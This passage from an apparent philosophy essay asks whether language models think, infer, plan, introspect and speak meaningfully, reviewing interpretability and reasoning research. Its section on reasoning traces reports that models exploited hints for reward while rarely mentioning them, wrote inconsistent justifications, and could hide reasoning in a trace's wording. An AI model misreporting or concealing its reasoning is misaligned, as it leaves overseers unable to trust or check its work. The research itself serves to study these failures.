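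Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the middle step. They recorded which California features were active in the same sentence about Oakland, and put these in place of the Texas features in the sentence about Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A model that was simply repeating a memorised sentence about Dallas should not have given that answer. But they also found that the model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

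In a medical example, the model was told that a woman 30 weeks pregnant had pain in her upper abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure. When asked for one more symptom to ask about, it suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the description. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem that it had also represented.

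Some of these steps also do not depend on a particular language. The model used many of the same features whether it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. This is hard to describe as a link between two words, because the same change worked for different words in each language.

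These experiments are strong evidence of thinking in the broad sense, if the model's internal states count as mental contents, but weaker evidence of inference. A sceptic can say that Dallas brought up Texas by association, and that Texas and "capital" brought up Austin, much as "yellow" and "fruit" might bring up a banana. Replacing Texas with California would then just start a different association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference requires a rule that applies whatever the US state is, but a stored list of states and capitals would give the same results. On Buckner's less demanding account, flexible use of the middle step could be enough for inference.

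The examples also show that such routes exist, but not how often models use them. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) mentions a similar circuit for such questions in Gemma-2, a much smaller model, so the route is not unique to Claude.

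### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for general rules, because the method taught in school works for any numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combined two calculations to add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another part calculated from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ended in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

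In a 2024 paper, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in several open models as a "bag of heuristics". They found that the arithmetic depended mostly on a small share of the neurons, many of which responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond to results between 150 and 180 and make all of those numbers more likely. If another does the same for results that end in 8, the two overlap only at 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons can narrow the choice to 158, so no single neuron has to work out the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose patterns fitted a problem, accuracy on that problem fell more than when they switched off other important neurons.

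"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studied neither followed a general algorithm nor merely remembered individual sums. They used a collection of rough rules, which can handle new problems but, unlike the method taught in school, may fail where too few of the rules apply.

The parts of the collection can still be surprisingly general. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a list of academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model had learned something about addition that it could also use outside arithmetic problems.

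*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares models that are good at sums such as 143 + 81 with models that are bad at them. In the good models, the attention modules mostly move information between tokens, and other modules, which process each token separately, combine that information. The weak models don't divide the work as clearly. This suggests that good arithmetic requires an organised procedure, though that procedure could still consist of heuristics.

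For people who think inference requires a rule that applies regardless of content, these findings count against the claim that language models make inferences, since which heuristics apply depends on the particular numbers. But people also know by heart that 6 + 9 is 15, and many estimate a sum before working it out. By Buckner's standard, combining several partial results to solve an unfamiliar sum is plausibly inference.

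### When the right answer is unlikely text

*Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues, suggests a less flattering explanation of some correct answers. They tested GPT-4 on simple formulas as well as the cipher. It was right about a third of the time when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, but never when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The two are about equally hard, but the first is much more common in text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

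Later in 2024, they tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces. It was much better than earlier models at unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on the cipher from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write longer traces when the answer was less likely.

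Training for reasoning therefore reduced the dependence on common text in some tasks but did not remove it. Both models are now old, so we can't tell from these figures how large the effect is in current ones. As with GPT-4's results on the cipher, this dependence does not rule out inference, but it makes a correct answer on familiar material weaker evidence of inference.

### Can networks handle variables?

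A variable is a placeholder that can take any value, such as *x* in a formula. In the rule that takes us from "this is F" and "if this is F, it is G" to "this is G", F and G are variables, and the rule works only if F stands for the same thing in both premises. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks would either fail to explain the ability to use such rules or turn out to be a way of building a traditional symbol-manipulating system.

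Millière and Buckner review evidence that networks can learn to keep track of which value belongs to which variable. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how a model processes text saying that one person lives in France and another in Thailand. They found that the model attaches something like a numbered tag to each person and the matching tag to that person's country. Exchanging the tags changed which country the model assigned to which person. The tags were independent of the particular names, as one would expect of a variable.

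In 2025, Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs in which variables get their values from other variables. If a program sets *a* to 5, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, the network must find that *c* is 5 and ignore unrelated chains. At first the network guessed among the numbers in the program. Then it relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the beginning. With more training, it learned to follow the chain systematically, using its activity as a kind of memory for looking up variables. Of these examples, this is the clearest case of training producing a general procedure, although the network was trained on only one kind of problem.

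Other experiments suggest the opposite. Transformers trained on artificial datasets do almost perfectly when a test puts familiar words into familiar sentence structures. In 2022, Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller found that these models failed almost completely when the structure was new, for example when phrases such as "on the table in the kitchen" were nested more deeply than in training. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues later argued that accidental patterns in how the dataset represented meanings had hurt the networks' performance, which improved considerably when the researchers removed these patterns.

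In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages so that it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy and made similar mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than its training had included, which would not be a problem for someone who understood "repeat".

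So networks can learn rule-like procedures, but they often learn something narrower. This undermines the claim that no such network could make inferences even in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, so it does not show that the models people talk to usually make such inferences. People are also less systematic than an ideal rule-follower, and Millière and Buckner note that part of the dispute is about whether a network has to match people or that ideal.

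### Do models plan what they will write?

A trained language model's network doesn't change as it writes, but it can still plan in at least one limited sense, by preparing for a word before writing it. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *When it Comes to AI* that a model "doesn't plot or plan or learn" because the same unchanging network produces every word, though he grants that the network may contain a lot of knowledge.

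Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", another rhyme, were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also put features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the new line ended in the chosen word, and it usually made sense. But they found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined.

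Several 2026 studies tested whether open models also plan words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word caused it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The largest of the five Qwen-3 models they studied closely, with 14 billion weights, correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, but the two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and boosting them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely.

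In couplets, the same models planned much less. Changing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second, but the words in between led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models mostly began the second line without planning its ending, then used the first line to choose the rhyme when the second was nearly finished.

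Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models, including some with only a billion weights. They changed the activity at the end of the first line so that the second would rhyme with a different sound. One Gemma model then wrote "bathed in golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing". To test whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Its word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, although the remaining text didn't mention a rhyme.

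Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers change the activity. Changing it at the last word of the first line can amount to telling the model that the line ended in a different word. The rhyme would then change even if the model only looked back at that word later. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word with the line break after it. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme:

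| Model | Could a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Did replacing the activity there change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, up to 63% of the time |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

Qwen and Llama contained the information at the line break but apparently did not use it there. Without the second experiment, all three models would have seemed to plan in the same way. Ma and Rui also did not find that the models generally plan far ahead. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the word eight tokens later did no better than guessing from word frequency.

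Some models therefore prepare for later words, though often only a few words ahead. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming resembles taking a step towards a goal. A sceptic can reply that "an accountant" is a common phrase, and that learning to produce it takes no more thought than learning to say "bless you" after a sneeze. The couplet about the rabbit is harder to explain as a stock phrase, but neither example is evidence of conscious deliberation.

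Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining might produce so little planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, so the mistake does not make the next word harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning.

### Can models report on their own states?

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but it had not used this method. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to add some other way. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model calculates its explanation separately, after giving the answer, and that the explanation may not draw on whatever produced the answer.

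Some of a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it could not find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer were active by default and that familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppressed them. When they activated the features for known names while the model answered the question about Batkin, it made up a sport. This circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is not quite the same as whether the model knows the answer. For example, the model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he did not write.

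Another test is whether a model can report something about itself that an outside observer could not work out. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations. It predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have some special access to their own tendencies. But Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Models also do not seem to have special access to their temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting is, and another model reading the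 same text can guess the setting just as well.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models' reports about their internal states more directly. He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept to them.

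In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. But if he had added activity for "bread" inside the model before that point, the model replied that it had intended the word. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier activity, not just against the conversation.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. These are the rates among usable replies at the layer where each model did best:

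| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, the word was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. Even the evidence for detection is less clear than the absence of false alarms suggests, because at one of the better settings, an injection also led Qwen to report 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to answer yes probably explains only part of the result.

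Smaller models did worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight open models with at most 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. Yet probes could detect the changes from the same activity with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another, and a model trained to report them made no mistakes in 200 trials. Without that training, the information in the models' activity did not reach their answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly reports signs of detection in a model's middle layers even when its output does not show them.

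A correct report may also require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, altered its activity during one of them and asked which one it was. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the right sentence 98% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 90% of the time in the most favourable conditions. Even in untrained networks with random weights, a probe could identify the sentence more often than chance. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model might learn to report it without being able to examine the rest of its own processing.

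*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that special access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. Training after the first stage probably matters too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models noticed injected concepts best when acting as the assistant that later training had taught them to be.

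A model may make inferences even if it knows little about its own states. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not require a thinker to know which rules it follows. Gottlieb and colleagues note that even Boghossian's stricter account does not require reasoners to represent their own thoughts. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. The shoppers explained their choice by the quality, and none mentioned the position. A model that misdescribes how it added two numbers has still added them, but we cannot learn its method just by asking.

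## Is a model's written reasoning thinking?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after giving its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the result. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can affect it. Buckner introduces *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, an essay on inner speech, with a passage from Plato's *Theaetetus* in which Socrates defines thought as the soul's silent conversation with itself. By that definition, a model that writes out questions, answers them and settles on a conclusion seems to be thinking.

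A model's written reasoning might be the steps by which it reaches its answer. But the text might have less to do with the answer than it seems. It might only report reasoning that happens elsewhere in the network, and report it wrongly, or it might be scratch text that helps for reasons unrelated to what the words mean.

Psychologists once had a similar disagreement about young children who talk to themselves. Buckner explains that Jean Piaget saw this talk as a by-product of not yet knowing how to converse, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helped children solve problems and later became inner speech.

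### How writing helps a network compute

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it revises its lists of numbers 126 times for each token, however hard the problem is. It can also use its results for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it computed. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token.

In an example from Lombrozo, someone asked GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700. It answered no, calculated that 0.60 × 700 = 420, and then corrected itself without being told it was wrong. The calculation became part of its input and changed what it wrote next.

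Written steps can also connect facts that never appeared together in training. Suppose a model has learned that 90% of high towns get snow, that 80% of snowy towns have a ski shop, and that 10% of other towns do. It has read nothing that links altitude to ski shops. If it first writes down whether a high town gets snow, it can use the figures it has learned. Assuming that altitude matters only because of snow, they give:

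probability of a ski shop = (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.73

Reinforcement learning then changes which traces the model tends to write. One common method has the model try the same problem several times and compares each score with the average. If one of four attempts at the problem about Albert's pizzas reaches the right answer, 48 slices, the average score is 0.25. The successful attempt scores 0.75 above the average, so training makes its whole output, including the trace, more likely.

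The score usually depends only on the answer. A trace that mistakenly gave Albert three 16-slice pizzas would also reach 48, and training would reinforce it just as strongly. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). Sound steps should reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, so this training probably favours sound reasoning overall. But it doesn't directly reward the model for describing accurately how it got its answer.

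### Hints that models use but do not mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces accurately report how a model reached its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

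Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of the traces in these cases included an acknowledgment of this. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

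Models also write misleading traces when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer, and justify it with a different argument each time.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out some of what caused its answer, but the steps it includes may still have played a part. Similarly, a student who glances at a neighbour's answer may work through the problem to see how to reach it. Her working leaves out the glance, and she may be biased towards the answer she saw, but she is still making inferences.

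Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that how much the trace contributes depends on the question's difficulty. They trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often do this long before the trace gave any sign of the answer. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high cut up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions it cut at most 30%, which suggests that the model needed much more of the trace to reach its answer.

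They also looked at places where a model wrote that it had made a mistake or had a sudden insight. These remarks appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the answer the model was heading towards. They are therefore more than a habit picked up from human writing.

People also leave out what influenced them, like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings. Lombrozo adds that an inaccurate explanation can still be useful. A child might check inside a shoe before putting it on because her parents do. If someone asks why, she may say that she is looking for spiders. That was not her reason, but if it is her parents' reason, she has worked out something true. So an inaccurate account of one's reasons doesn't rule out thinking, in a child or a machine.

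### Traces about the wrong problem

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the content of a trace matters. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using traces from a standard search program called A*. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to the distance left if there were no walls. A cell five steps from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, gets 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The program next explores the cell with the lowest total, and the trace records each cell it considers. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step of a network's trace, which is very hard with traces in ordinary language.

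One network trained on 500,000 mazes with their solutions and correct traces. Another trained on the same mazes and solutions, but each maze came with the trace for a different maze.

| Training text | New mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid trace | Mazes solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – | – |
| Solutions and correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% |
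| Solutions and swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% |

The swapped traces helped as much as the correct ones, although they described the wrong mazes. Reinforcement learning then raised the network with swapped traces to almost perfect accuracy, but its traces were still never valid. After training on a different type of maze, the network with swapped traces solved 95.4% of unfamiliar cave-like layouts, compared with 62.1% for the network with correct traces.

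We don't know why irrelevant traces help. Writing more tokens may give the network more room to compute. The tokens might also carry information that people cannot see. Young cites research by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that models can hide reasoning in the wording of a trace. Either way, the network with swapped traces found a path through the maze without following the steps it wrote down.

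*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) cites experiments of this kind as a reason not to call such text thoughts. The experiments show that a trace can improve a model's answers without being a record of reasoning. But these networks were trained only on mazes, and with irrelevant traces, so the content could not matter in the usual way. A model trained on human explanations may use the content of its traces more.

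One way to test whether a trace is part of a model's reasoning is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Young describes an experiment in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them. The answers depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and hardly at all in others. So even for one model, there is probably no single answer to whether its traces are part of its reasoning.

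### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked at what happens as problems get longer. They worked at Apple, and their paper received wide press coverage as evidence that models cannot really reason. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is available along the way. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves:

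| Disks | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models tested began to fail completely at around eight. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of room left. Even when the instructions included a method for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same size.

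In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. At about 10 tokens a move, the solution for 13 disks would not fit into the 64,000 tokens the models could write, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Another puzzle, about ferrying actors and their agents across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

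Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the largest towers and the impossible river crossings, but stood by their conclusions. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 moves, long before they ran out of space. Shojaee and colleagues also objected that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data, so writing one does not show understanding. They cited the Chinese room to argue that someone can use a tool well without understanding the problem.

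Occasional slips cannot fully explain the failures either. If a model were equally likely to slip at every move, a first mistake after about 40 moves would suggest an error rate of about 2.5% per move. The model would then complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle without a mistake only 46% of the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 0.46), but Claude was nearly perfect at it. Something about the larger puzzles made each move harder.

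Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that each side was partly right. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so long answers were no longer a problem, and it still failed at about eight disks. But it reliably solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

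Two 2026 papers continue this research. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reports similar sudden failures in a study of nine kinds of puzzle, although the models it tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was old by then. *LEAD* has models write down the position of the pieces after every move, to distinguish choosing bad moves from losing track of the position.

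These failures are good evidence that the models tested could not reliably follow an explicit rule for hundreds of steps. That counts against the idea that they worked by the kind of general rules Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. But it doesn't show that the models made no inferences. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, and solving a river puzzle with few solutions takes more ingenuity than repeating a known pattern.

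### What the 2026 proofs required

Since then, models have done mathematics much harder than these puzzles. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that the model solved this geometry problem with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics.

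On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for short periods. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) identifies a new auxiliary differential equation as the key to the proof. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. People had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

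On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof by one of their models that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of calculation. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. A table with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 gives:

determinant = (1 × 4) − (2 × 3) = −2

permanent = (1 × 4) + (2 × 3) = 10

In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) works through a larger table, with the numbers 1 to 9 in three rows, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450. The two formulas differ only in their signs, but the determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts. For a table with 100 rows, a computer can find the determinant in roughly a million steps, while the fastest known method for the permanent takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

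Finding one fast method is enough to show that the determinant is easy to calculate, but showing that the permanent is hard requires ruling out every fast method that uses only addition and multiplication, including methods nobody has thought of. Testing examples can never establish this. A proof has to find a property shared by all the functions that such fast methods can calculate, and show that the permanent lacks it.

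Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains how much each proof established. A method counts as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rows, n. Anthropic's proof shows that, for some positive constant c, the permanent needs at least this many steps when n is large:

e^(c × (ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (ln n)^(1/3))

The power on the right-hand side keeps growing with n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound that has the same consequence.

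*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at important points. It also cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thinks the proofs go far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. Both companies also published versions that a computer program can check step by step.

### Could a machine find such proofs without inference?

A sceptic might say that the models found these proofs by trial and error, much as evolution produced the eye. They could propose steps by association and use a checking program to reject the bad ones until something worked. Blind trial and error would not be enough, because a long proof can go wrong in too many ways, but association can guide the search. Mathematicians also get ideas by association, as when a problem reminds them of one they have solved before.

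The sceptic can also point to the help the models received. Scientific American describes the prompt for one of OpenAI's proofs, which included instructions to divide the work among up to 64 agents working in parallel. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. Like Marcus and his co-authors, he suspects that some open problems seem hard because few people have worked on them. That seems unlikely for VP ≠ VNP, which experts had long regarded as a step towards the most famous problem in computer science.

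None of this explains how a model writes a long, new argument in which each step follows from earlier ones. A checking program can reject a bad step, but the model still has to propose a good one, and whether a step is good depends on exactly what the proof has established so far. A system that can do this repeatedly, on material no one has written about before, is responding to logical support and not only to familiar wording, which is inference by Buckner's standard.

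It is less clear whether written reasoning counts as thinking on stricter theories. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require general logical rules, but the network might propose steps using a large collection of rough rules, as smaller models do in arithmetic. Boghossian would ask whether the model takes the earlier steps to support the next one. We can't answer either question from a finished proof, because it shows that the steps are valid but not how the model found them.

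### Learning by thinking

People can learn something without observing anything new, which Lombrozo calls learning by thinking. In one of her examples, a driver knows that it is Wednesday and that she should not park in a certain place on Wednesdays, but she has not put the two together. When she does, she learns that she should not park there today. This seems paradoxical, because the driver already had all the information. Lombrozo's answer is that thinking puts the information into a form the driver can use, just as converting a number from Roman numerals makes it easier to see whether it is even.

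Models can also learn from their own written reasoning. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on a set of problems. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces does something similar on a much larger scale.

Premise 1 of the argument about language models, that the machine learned without thinking, therefore fits pretraining better than these later stages. If some traces are thinking, a model trained on them gained some of its abilities much as a student gets better at algebra, by working through problems.

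A defender of the premise can reply that the weight updates still take no account of what the tokens mean. The training program calculates how to make some tokens more likely and others less likely, and it would do the same if the tokens were nonsense. The same procedure trained the network with swapped traces, which reached 99.5% accuracy while writing about the wrong mazes. So learning from successful traces is not always learning by thinking.

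But the same could be said about people. When someone works out a proof and remembers it, the connections between her brain cells presumably change through chemical processes that work the same way whether or not the proof is valid. We still say that she learned by thinking, because her thinking led to the changes. Whether a model learned by thinking likewise depends on whether its traces were part of thinking. Someone who defends premise 1 by insisting that traces are never part of thinking assumes that the model was not thinking when it wrote them, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

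## Do language models say anything, or only produce sentences?

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot for the quickest way across a river, and it replies, "The bridge is closed." She will probably take this as a warning. But has the model told her anything, or has it only produced a sentence that would be a warning if a person had written it?

### What sentences mean and what speakers mean

"The bridge is closed" literally means that a certain bridge is closed, but a speaker can mean something different by it. If a friend suggests driving into town and you answer "The bridge is closed", you probably mean that the trip would take too long. Philosophers call this speaker meaning.

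Paul Grice gave the best-known account of speaker meaning in 1957. He held that you mean something by an utterance if you intend it to affect your hearer, and intend this to happen partly because she recognises your intention. Suppose you want a driver to believe that the bridge is closed. If you secretly drag a barrier across the road, you haven't told her anything, because your plan works only if she doesn't know you put it there. If you say "The bridge is closed", you want her to see that you are trying to inform her, and to believe you for that reason.

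Literal meaning can also differ from what the speaker had in mind. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a doctor who wants to remind her child about a school test at 4pm but sends the message to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at 4pm, he can fairly say he was following her instructions.

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims about chatbots that cannot all be true:

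- Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
- Sentences are meaningful only if whoever produces them has intentions to communicate.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Stone and Stojnić themselves deny that meaning requires these intentions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots do have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that chatbots' sentences mean nothing.

### The argument that chatbots' sentences are meaningless

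Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from two premises:

1. What a system writes has a literal meaning only if the system has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have the right intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention decides which kind of bat her sentence is about, even though her hearers have good reason to interpret it differently. Similarly, "the bridge" could mean a road over a river or the place where a captain steers a ship.

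They then extend the point to all words. Marks on a page have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks can belong to different languages or dialects. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. So something must connect a speaker's words to one set of conventions, and they think only her intentions and beliefs can do this.

These intentions need not be conscious or deliberate, since children speak meaningfully too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an inner representation to behaviour. If Sita says "bat" because of her concept of the animal, she intends to talk about the animal.

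The misdirected message is not a counterexample to premise 1, because the doctor did intend to say something. A harder case is someone who mutters "The bridge is closed" in her sleep. She means nothing by it, yet she seems to have produced an English sentence with its ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that her knowledge of English still connects her words to its conventions, but then the sentence's meaning depends on her knowledge rather than on an intention.

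For premise 2, they argue that a model receives the same number for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that a model trained to predict tokens could at most have beliefs about tokens. They also argue that because the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, nothing identifies its data as language.

The word "bat" enters the network as the same number whichever meaning it has, but later layers take account of the earlier text, so "bat" after "vampire" produces different activity from "bat" after "baseball". As with Stoljar and Zhang's argument, the fact that a model was trained on tokens does not show that what it learns is only about tokens.

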